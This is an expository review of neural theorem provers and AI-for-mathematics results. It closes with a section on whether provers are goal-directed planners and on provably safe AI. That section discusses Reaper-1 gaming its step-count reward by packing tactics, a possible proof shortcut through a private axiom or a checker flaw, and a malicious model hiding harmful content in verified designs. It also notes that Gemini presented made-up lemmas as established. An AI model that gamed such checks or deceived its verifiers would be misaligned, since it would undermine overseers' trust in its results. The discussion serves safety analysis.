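*Reap* describes a search program and Reaper-1, a prover that uses it. Its network has 1.7 billion parameters, with policy and value outputs. Reaper-1's search closely follows AlphaProof's, but the code and the trained network are public, and the researchers tested several parts separately.

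With 32 searches of up to 8,192 simulations per problem, Reaper-1 solved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems. When the researchers fixed the predicted value of every state at zero, it still solved 193. On those 193 problems, the average proof grew from 16.5 to 17.4 tactics.

Value estimates made a bigger difference in some older provers, such as HyperTree Proof Search and InternLM2.5-StepProver. The *Reap* test removed only the value estimates and kept the tree search. The search still counted 1 for every tactic, so it could still leave a line that was growing too long. The policy had also learned from proofs that value-guided searches had found. And with 32 long searches per problem, the prover had many chances to make up for poor guidance, so the value estimates might matter more with fewer or shorter searches.

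Longer searches didn't add much either. Reaper-1 solved 188 problems with 512 simulations per search, 194 with either 2,048 or 4,096, and 195 with 8,192. Even the smallest budget allows over 16,000 simulations per problem across the 32 searches, so these results don't show how Reaper-1 would do without search.

The size of the successful search trees gives a better idea. The researchers compared Reaper-1 before reinforcement learning, after four of its five stages, and at the end:

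| | Before | After four stages | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 244 | 152 | 191 | 195 |
| States in the successful tree, mean | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
| States in the successful tree, median | 901 | 3 | 3 |
| Tactics in the proof, mean | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Characters per tactic, median | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Lean calls in the whole test | 24.6 million | 18.0 million | 6.0 million |
| Lean running time in the whole test | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

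The figures for trees, proofs and tactic length cover the 151 problems that all three versions solved. (One table in the paper prints the first mean as 2.368 states. The appendix has 2,368, which fits the reported drop of 2,206 states by the fourth stage.)

The median tree had only three states, so the trained prover found at least half of these proofs almost immediately. For those problems, the search did little more than check the policy's first few suggestions. But these are the easier problems, since Reaper-1 could solve them before reinforcement learning. The 44 problems that only the later versions solved may have needed much larger trees.

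Heavier tactics explain part of the reduction in proof length, but not most of the reduction in tree size. After four stages, the mean tree had already shrunk by 93%, while the median tactic had grown by only four characters. The policy had learned to pick better tactics and to make more use of Lean's automatic solvers, which do some searching themselves. Lean's total running time rose by half over those four stages, although the number of calls to Lean fell by a quarter.

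The fifth stage changed the proofs. One miniF2F problem is to prove that the sum of the first n cubes equals the square of the sum of the first n numbers. The fourth-stage prover started an induction, repeatedly simplified the same expressions, began a second induction inside the first, and eventually completed the proof. The final version used one induction, rewrote the square and the sum, and finished by treating even and odd numbers separately.

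Access to the right library theorems mattered more than the value output. Reaper-1 receives eight suggested theorems for each proof state from a separate retrieval model. It solved 195 problems with that model, but only 185 with one of Lean's two rule-based selectors and 165 with the other. The comparison puts the selectors at a disadvantage because Reaper-1 was trained with the retrieval model's suggestions. The retrieval model has 8 billion parameters, several times as many as the prover.

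The strongest evidence for search in *Reap* is the rise from 152 to 195 problems, because Reaper-1 learned during reinforcement learning from proofs found by its own tree searches. But training may not need a tree. Whole-proof provers also improve by expert iteration or by reinforcement learning from a proof assistant's verdicts, as *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes. Their "expert" is the same network with many attempts and a reliable checker. *Reap* has no version trained without tree search, so it can't show how much the tree contributed.

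### Whole-proof provers on the same benchmark

*OProver* (2026) concludes from recent results that whole-proof generation has become a competitive approach. The scores collected in *Reap* support this. All of those below are for pass@32, and a dash means that no score is listed:

| Prover | Method | miniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | Whole proof | 86.1% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Whole proof | 84.6% | 25 of 660 |
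| Reaper-1 (1.7B) | Tree search | 79.9% | 21 of 660 |
| Kimina-Prover-7B | Whole proof | 78.3% | – |
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | Whole proof | 76.6% | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Whole proof | 75.6% | 9 of 660 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver-7B | Tree search | 63.8% | – |

The budgets are nominally equal but involve very different amounts of Lean use. Lean checks at most 32 files per problem for Goedel-Prover-V2. Reaper-1's final test averaged about 24,500 Lean calls per problem, though the median was 257.

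Counting only Lean calls would be unfair to Reaper-1, because whole-proof provers typically write a long chain of reasoning with each proof. Computing time would be a better measure. Reaper-1's test took about three hours on 32 A100 GPUs and 800 processor cores, or roughly 24 GPU-minutes and ten core-hours per problem. *Reap* has no equivalent figures for the other provers.

Reaper-1 and the smallest Kimina-Prover are the closest match in size, with 1.7 billion parameters each. Reaper-1 solves about eight more problems. It solves ten fewer than before when the better of the two rule-based selectors replaces its retrieval model, so its lead may come as much from retrieval as from search.

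With 2,048 attempts per problem, the largest Pythagoras-Prover comes within five points of AlphaProof's miniF2F score, though the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Systems labeled "whole-proof" can also do a good deal of search. *Reap* counts Seed-Prover, the forerunner of Seed-Prover 1.5, among them, but notes that such systems now use larger models and elaborate procedures for producing an answer. So a high score from one of them doesn't show that writing a proof in one go is enough.

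*Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) treats whole-proof generation itself as a search through complete attempts, in which the system builds no tree but still has to choose which attempt to work on next. It keeps one current best proof and repairs it using the compiler's errors. A repaired version replaces the current one only if it wins a direct comparison. When progress stalls, two different models write new proofs and the system picks a new starting point.

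### Four agents and nine Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left more than 1,200 problems that an online catalogue now tracks. By early February 2026, volunteers had stated 353 of the open ones in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried all 353 with a system called AlphaProof Nexus. (George Tsoukalas was also first author of the PutnamBench paper.)

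The system comes in four versions:

- **The basic agent** runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that don't communicate. Each starts from a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the proof. It edits the file, and Lean checks the file after every edit. If the proof is still incomplete when a session ends, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session continues from that file.
- **The basic agent with AlphaProof** can also send open subgoals to AlphaProof. It receives a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.
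- **The evolutionary agent** has no access to AlphaProof. Its copies of Gemini share a collection of proof sketches, and each session starts from a sketch that a selection rule draws from the collection.
- **The full agent** combines the shared collection with AlphaProof. Each session allows up to 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof.

A run of the full agent on problem 125 shows how the models divide the work. The problem concerns the sums you get by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The goal is to determine whether these sums always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far you count. Gemini guessed that they don't and wrote a proof sketch with four claims left to prove. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but couldn't prove the main one. Gemini judged that claim too large for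 a single step and broke it up using the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 nearly coincide. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained in under three minutes.

The full agent solved nine of the 353 problems, with a limit of 3,000 sessions on each. Two of the nine, both parts of problem 12, had been open for 56 years. Each success cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures.

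The researchers then ran all four agents on the nine solved problems. To their surprise, the basic agent solved all nine as well. On six problems, every agent succeeded in at least 70% of its attempts. The other three separated them more clearly:

| Agent | Problem 125 | Problem 138 | Problem 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| Basic with AlphaProof | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Evolutionary | 0% | 50% | 30% |
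| Full | 50% | 100% | 10% |

Each percentage comes from ten attempts with ten copies of Gemini per attempt. The full agent cost between a fifth and half as much per proof as either basic version on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on most of the others. These costs exclude AlphaProof, which added roughly $60 per problem. The researchers estimate that including it wouldn't change the comparison.

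The choice of problems makes these results harder to interpret. The researchers picked the nine because the full agent had already solved them, so the basic agent could at best match it. Nobody ran the basic agent on the other 344, where it might have solved some problems that the full agent missed. The choice also favoured the full agent if some of its original successes were lucky. Problem 152 looks like one of these, because the full agent solved it in only one of ten new attempts, while the basic agent solved it in eight.

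The evolutionary and full agents differ only in whether they can call AlphaProof, so comparing them shows its contribution most clearly. With AlphaProof, successes rose from none to five on problem 125 and from five to ten on problem 138, but fell from three to one on problem 152. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a tree search can help with hard problems when a language model chooses the subgoals. These searches were short, typically limited to 400 simulations per subgoal.

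On its own, AlphaProof's tree search solved none of the nine problems, even with about 64 TPU-hours for each. The researchers didn't use test-time reinforcement learning, AlphaProof's strongest method, which takes far more computing time and might still solve some of them.

Changing the language model had a larger effect than changing the agent. When the cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems. Each model had 100 attempts and 24 hours per problem. Gemini 3.0 Flash also solved none when it could call AlphaProof, so tree search on the subgoals didn't make up for a weaker model.

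Tsoukalas and colleagues say they built the full agent because simple loops had performed poorly on competition problems when they planned the project. They credit the basic agent's success to better language models and to Lean's feedback, and expect that the full agent's remaining advantage may shrink as models improve.

### PUCT for whole attempts

The evolutionary and full agents choose between sketches much as AlphaZero chooses between moves, though they don't search through tactics. They have the same problem as a step-level prover without a value function, because Lean can't rank unfinished sketches by how promising they are.

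A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, supplies that judgement. It ranks seven sketches at a time by how clear the strategy is, how plausible the remaining claims are, and how new the approach is. A statistical model turns these rankings into a strength λ for each sketch, and then into an Elo rating like a chess player's:

Elo = 1200 + 400 · log₁₀ λ

The chance that sketch A ranks above sketch B is λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). A sketch rated 1,520 should therefore rank above one rated 1,480 about 56% of the time.

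To start a new session, the agent takes the 64 highest-rated sketches and rescales their ratings so that they run from 0 to 1. It then picks the sketch with the highest score:

q + 0.2 · √(ΣV) / (v + 1)

Here q is the rescaled rating, v is the number of times the agent has already picked this sketch, and ΣV is the total number of picks among the 64. Suppose the total is 25, so that the bonus for an unused sketch is 1:

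| Sketch | q | v | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 9 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The agent picks B. That lowers B's score to 1.14, so C comes next despite its poor rating. Sketch A has the best rating, but nine sessions have already started from it.

This is AlphaZero's rule without the policy's probabilities. The agent also has no backup step, so ten failed sessions from a sketch reduce its bonus, but only further rankings change its rating. The agent also shows Gemini two other sketches along with the chosen one and sometimes suggests combining their ideas, which AlphaZero can't do.

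The steps are also much larger. One AlphaProof simulation adds a few tactics to the tree, while one session here can make 90 edits to a file. The full agent's limit of 3,000 sessions is comparable to the number of simulations in a medium-sized AlphaProof search, but each session takes far more computation.

The researchers also found a weakness in the ratings. Many of the highest-rated sketches for a sample of unsolved problems had made little real progress. Some had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Others relied on lemmas that Gemini had made up but described as established results.

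The selection rule also helps only when several copies of Gemini work in parallel. With one copy, starting each session from a selected sketch did worse than continuing from the last sketch, as the basic agent does.

### General models that prove first and formalise later

AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean's feedback throughout its search. More recent results from OpenAI suggest that a general model may not need Lean until after it has found the argument.

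OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in summer 2026, presents results on ten long-standing research problems. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into papers, and it then formalised each one in Lean. OpenAI puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens. Simon Willison takes this to be the cost per solution and points out in *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) that OpenAI didn't report how many other problems it had tried without success.

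OpenAI published a much larger release on 6 October 2026, containing 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. The exceptions included a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

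If that account is right, it is the strongest evidence so far that a good enough model can succeed without an elaborate search around it. But OpenAI hasn't released the model, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can reproduce them. Even a single agent may explore many approaches in three hours of computing, and outsiders can't see how it divides that time. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups.

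The release also gives little information about where search might still help. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the 372 solved problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI gave its agents, and that the company didn't publish data on the failures. It is unclear whether a tree search or a population of sketches would have solved any of the rest.

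Working outside Lean makes errors easier to miss. Only 127 of the solved problems came with machine-checkable proofs, according to the Hindustan Times. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. A prover that searches in Lean can't return a proof with a sign error, because the kernel would reject it.

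## Is a theorem prover a goal-directed planner in the sense that matters for safety?

A proof assistant's kernel rejects a flawed proof no matter who or what wrote it, and some AI safety researchers want to use this property to make AI systems safe. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI systems should run only code that carries a formal proof of its own safety, on hardware that blocks all other code. Checking such a proof takes little compute, and even a hostile, superhuman AI system can't prove a false theorem. People could therefore rely on its proofs without trusting the system.

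Writing the proofs is the hard part of verifying software. People have built and verified a few complete systems, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, but only with enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI provers to make this work fast and routine, and they name GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search among the foundations for this.

A related approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For a robot that installs solar panels, the specification might rule out damage to the roof, and the verifier would have to prove that the robot causes no such damage in any situation the world model allows.

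Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate specification for an AI system that talks to people. The specification would have to let the system change someone's mind but not manipulate them. They also point out that a proof about the world model guarantees nothing if the real world differs from it. Supporters reply that many valuable tasks need little conversation, and that a monitor could switch the system to a safe mode when the world model starts to fail.

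Both proposals need strong provers, so it matters whether building them also builds general planners. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI argue that a prover could become very powerful without having dangerous capabilities. Whether they are right depends partly on what "planner" means:

- an algorithm that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, using a model of what each action does
- a method that carries over to other domains
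- a system that pursues aims in the world

### Proof search as planning

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Planning algorithms fit this definition, but a bottle cap does not, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

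AlphaProof clearly fits this definition. Its plans consist of tactics, Lean computes exactly what each tactic does, and the search gives priority to plans that close every goal in few steps. HyperTree Proof Search and BFS-Prover also fit it, although BFS-Prover ranks unfinished plans by the probability the policy assigns them, not by how close they are to a proof.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is harder to classify. The software around it only samples complete proofs and checks them, so any search would have to happen in the network's written reasoning or its internal computation. Its success rate can't show whether it meets the definition, which depends on how a system works internally.

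Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that is itself an optimiser a "mesa-optimiser". They worry that training could give it an objective that nobody chose. In their example, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

AlphaProof's programmers wrote its search procedure, so people can inspect at least part of its planning. But that part can shrink as the network improves. Training shrank Reaper-1's search trees on easier problems so much that it relied mostly on the network's choice of tactics and on Lean's automatic solvers. The network may simply have learned which tactics suit which goals, so this doesn't show that it had learned to search. But a record of the search then explains less about how the prover found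 the proof.

### What carries over to other domains

AlphaZero-style planning has already been applied in several domains. Hubert and colleagues list board games, quantum dynamics, sorting algorithms and matrix multiplication, and AlphaProof added formal proofs. They present their work as a step towards agents that can find solutions in "complex, open-ended environments", with mathematics as a place to develop the necessary abilities.

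A method can carry over to a new domain even if the trained network does not. AlphaProof needed its own training data and reinforcement learning to prove theorems, rather than inheriting that skill from a network that played chess. Using the method in another domain would also require an automatic way to check success, a large set of problems and a good simulator. Software tests provide some of this, but a business negotiation provides very little.

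Work on provers could still speed up progress in general planning, because engineers can reuse the search algorithms and training techniques elsewhere. Restricting access to a prover's network wouldn't prevent that. This is a drawback of the safety proposals even if the prover remains narrow.

A prover can also solve some planning problems if someone states them as theorems. For example, the puzzle of measuring one litre with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug leads to the theorem that there are whole numbers a and b with 5a = 3b + 1. Choosing a = 2 and b = 3 proves it and gives the outline of a plan, which is to fill the large jug twice and empty the small one three times, pouring from large to small in between. The prover doesn't need any information about water, but the plan fails if a jug leaks and the theorem doesn't account for it.

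More of the physical world could become available to provers in this way. A contributor to *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a LessWrong forum discussion, writes that many engineering disciplines, chemical physics among them, are working to represent their basic models in proof assistants such as Lean. A prover trained on pure mathematics might then help design machines or chemical processes.

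The published evaluations of AlphaProof and Reaper-1 didn't test whether practice at proving makes a network better at planning elsewhere. Hubert and colleagues used competition mathematics, while *Reap* used five Lean benchmarks and leaves open whether its findings would hold even in another proof assistant. Purgał and Kaliszyk's adversarial method worked on both logic and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, but they compared two ways of training and didn't test whether practice on theorems improves play in Sokoban.

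A direct test could give a network planning tasks outside mathematics, such as scheduling deliveries, before and after proof training. Comparing it with a second copy given the same amount of other training would show whether proofs in particular had helped.

Even within mathematics, AlphaProof did far better in number theory than in combinatorics. Poorer training data may explain part of the gap, because the translator had much more trouble with combinatorics.

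### Does a prover have aims outside the proof?

Hubinger and colleagues are especially concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world. AlphaProof's objective, to close the goals of a given statement in few tactics, has a meaning in Lean but not in real-world settings such as an office or a power station.

Several features of AlphaProof support the view that a prover can stay narrow. People or the matchmaker choose the statement and the budget, and each attempt ends with a proof, a disproof or a timeout. AlphaProof can create subgoals, but only as steps towards settling that statement. A failed attempt increases the next budget, but training can't teach AlphaProof to fail on purpose because it never trains on failed attempts.

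A theorem prover's planning depends on conditions that are rare outside Lean. Lean returns the exact result of each tactic, and the search can restore any earlier state, so it never has to be careful about irreversible steps or gather information before acting. It also doesn't have to predict what people will do. A planner for the physical world would need all of these abilities, and proof search doesn't train the network in any of them.

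The network's training is narrower than a general language model's, but it covers more than tactics. The first stage included code as well as mathematical text, so the network has learned a good deal about software. Lean is also a programming language, and code that runs inside a proof can in principle read or write files. How closed the environment is therefore depends on the restrictions engineers place around Lean.

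None of this gives AlphaProof goals about the outside world. It is a strong planner for proofs, but there is only weak evidence that it has a broader kind of agency. This conclusion doesn't apply to every system that proves theorems.

### When a general model does the planning

Reaper-1's network started as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general language model trained on ordinary text before Lean. AlphaProof Nexus relies much more on a general model, with Gemini 3.1 Pro planning the proof and AlphaProof as an optional tool. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe a wider shift from specially trained provers to simple loops around general models.

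The results on the nine Erdős problems weaken the argument for separate, narrow provers. AlphaProof's tree search alone failed on these problems, and success depended on Gemini, a highly capable general model. Gemini's knowledge covers people and computers as well as proofs, and it could carry out plans in other settings if given suitable tools.

Restrictions around the model keep AlphaProof Nexus narrow. Gemini can edit only marked parts of the Lean file, and a validator checks that the theorem hasn't changed in an unsafe way. These restrictions may work well, but they have to constrain a model with far more knowledge than the task requires. AlphaProof's network poses less of a problem because it never acquired much of that knowledge.

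However, safety proofs may not require research-level mathematical ability. Many proofs about software are long and repetitive but not conceptually deep, and a specialised prover might handle them. The results on Erdős problems are weak evidence of how well a prover would do that kind of work.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal also doesn't require a narrow prover. They expect people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, while AI systems write the code and proofs. If a general model writes a false proof, the kernel rejects it. For a fixed theorem, people only need to know whether the kernel accepted the proof, so the model has very little opportunity to influence them.

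A malicious model has more opportunity to cause harm when it also designs something. It could hide a harmful message in unimportant details of a machine and still prove that the machine met its specification. Separating design from proof would reduce the risk, but Tegmark and Omohundro note that producing code and proof together is often better. AlphaProof Nexus already does this on a small scale. In one optimisation problem, it searched for an algorithm's settings and a proof of its speed at the same time, and found settings with a stronger guarantee.

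People may also want to read the proofs. The mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus found even its failed attempts useful for understanding a problem. They would lose that benefit if the system reported only whether the kernel accepted a proof.

Checking the final proof also does not limit what a model does during the search. A general model with internet access, for example, could cause harm before it submits anything to the kernel. The safety case for an untrusted prover therefore needs both a trustworthy checker and tight control over the prover's tools.

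### Fewer steps, but not less work

A system can optimise the wrong thing without having aims. Reaper-1 learned to reduce its step count by packing several operations into one tactic, partly with Lean's `<;>`, which runs a second tactic on every goal left by the first. For example, a prover can prove 0 ≤ a² ∧ 0 ≤ b² by splitting the goal with `constructor` and then running `positivity` on each half, which makes the longest branch two tactics long. Writing `constructor <;> positivity` does the same work but counts as one tactic.

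The share of Reaper-1's tactics that used `<;>` rose from 2.9% before reinforcement learning to 4.5% after four stages and 23.9% after the fifth. Partway through the fifth stage, the researchers began keeping at most two proofs per theorem for training, those with the lowest estimated step counts. This directly favoured packing tactics into fewer steps, although other changes in that stage may also have contributed to the rise.

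Hubinger and colleagues would class this as an outer alignment problem, a gap between the training objective and what the designers want. (An inner alignment problem is a gap between the training objective and the objective a mesa-optimiser has learned.) Reaper-1's behaviour requires no hidden objective, because training rewarded exactly what it did. The behaviour can also be useful, since a compact tactic can make a proof easier to find. *Reap* suggests adding running time, text length or a finer measure of complexity to the objective.

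AlphaProof's reward creates the same incentive, and its software also contained a more serious shortcut. To test one subgoal at a time, the software temporarily closes the others with `internalSorry`, a private axiom that can close any goal. If the network learned to call that axiom from a tactic, it could appear to finish any proof in one step. The team restricted the axiom's visibility to discourage this, and the final check of the proof's axioms would catch any proof that used it. A strong search might still find a flaw in the checker that lets a false proof through.

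A proof that passes the final check is correct, but it can still prove the wrong statement. AlphaProof Nexus proved formal versions of two Erdős problems in which "density" had a different meaning from the one intended. The researchers corrected the statements, and it solved those too. Before the agent tried any of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, the researchers required it to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. Safety specifications would need similar tests, but there is no published list of correct answers for how a robot should behave around people.
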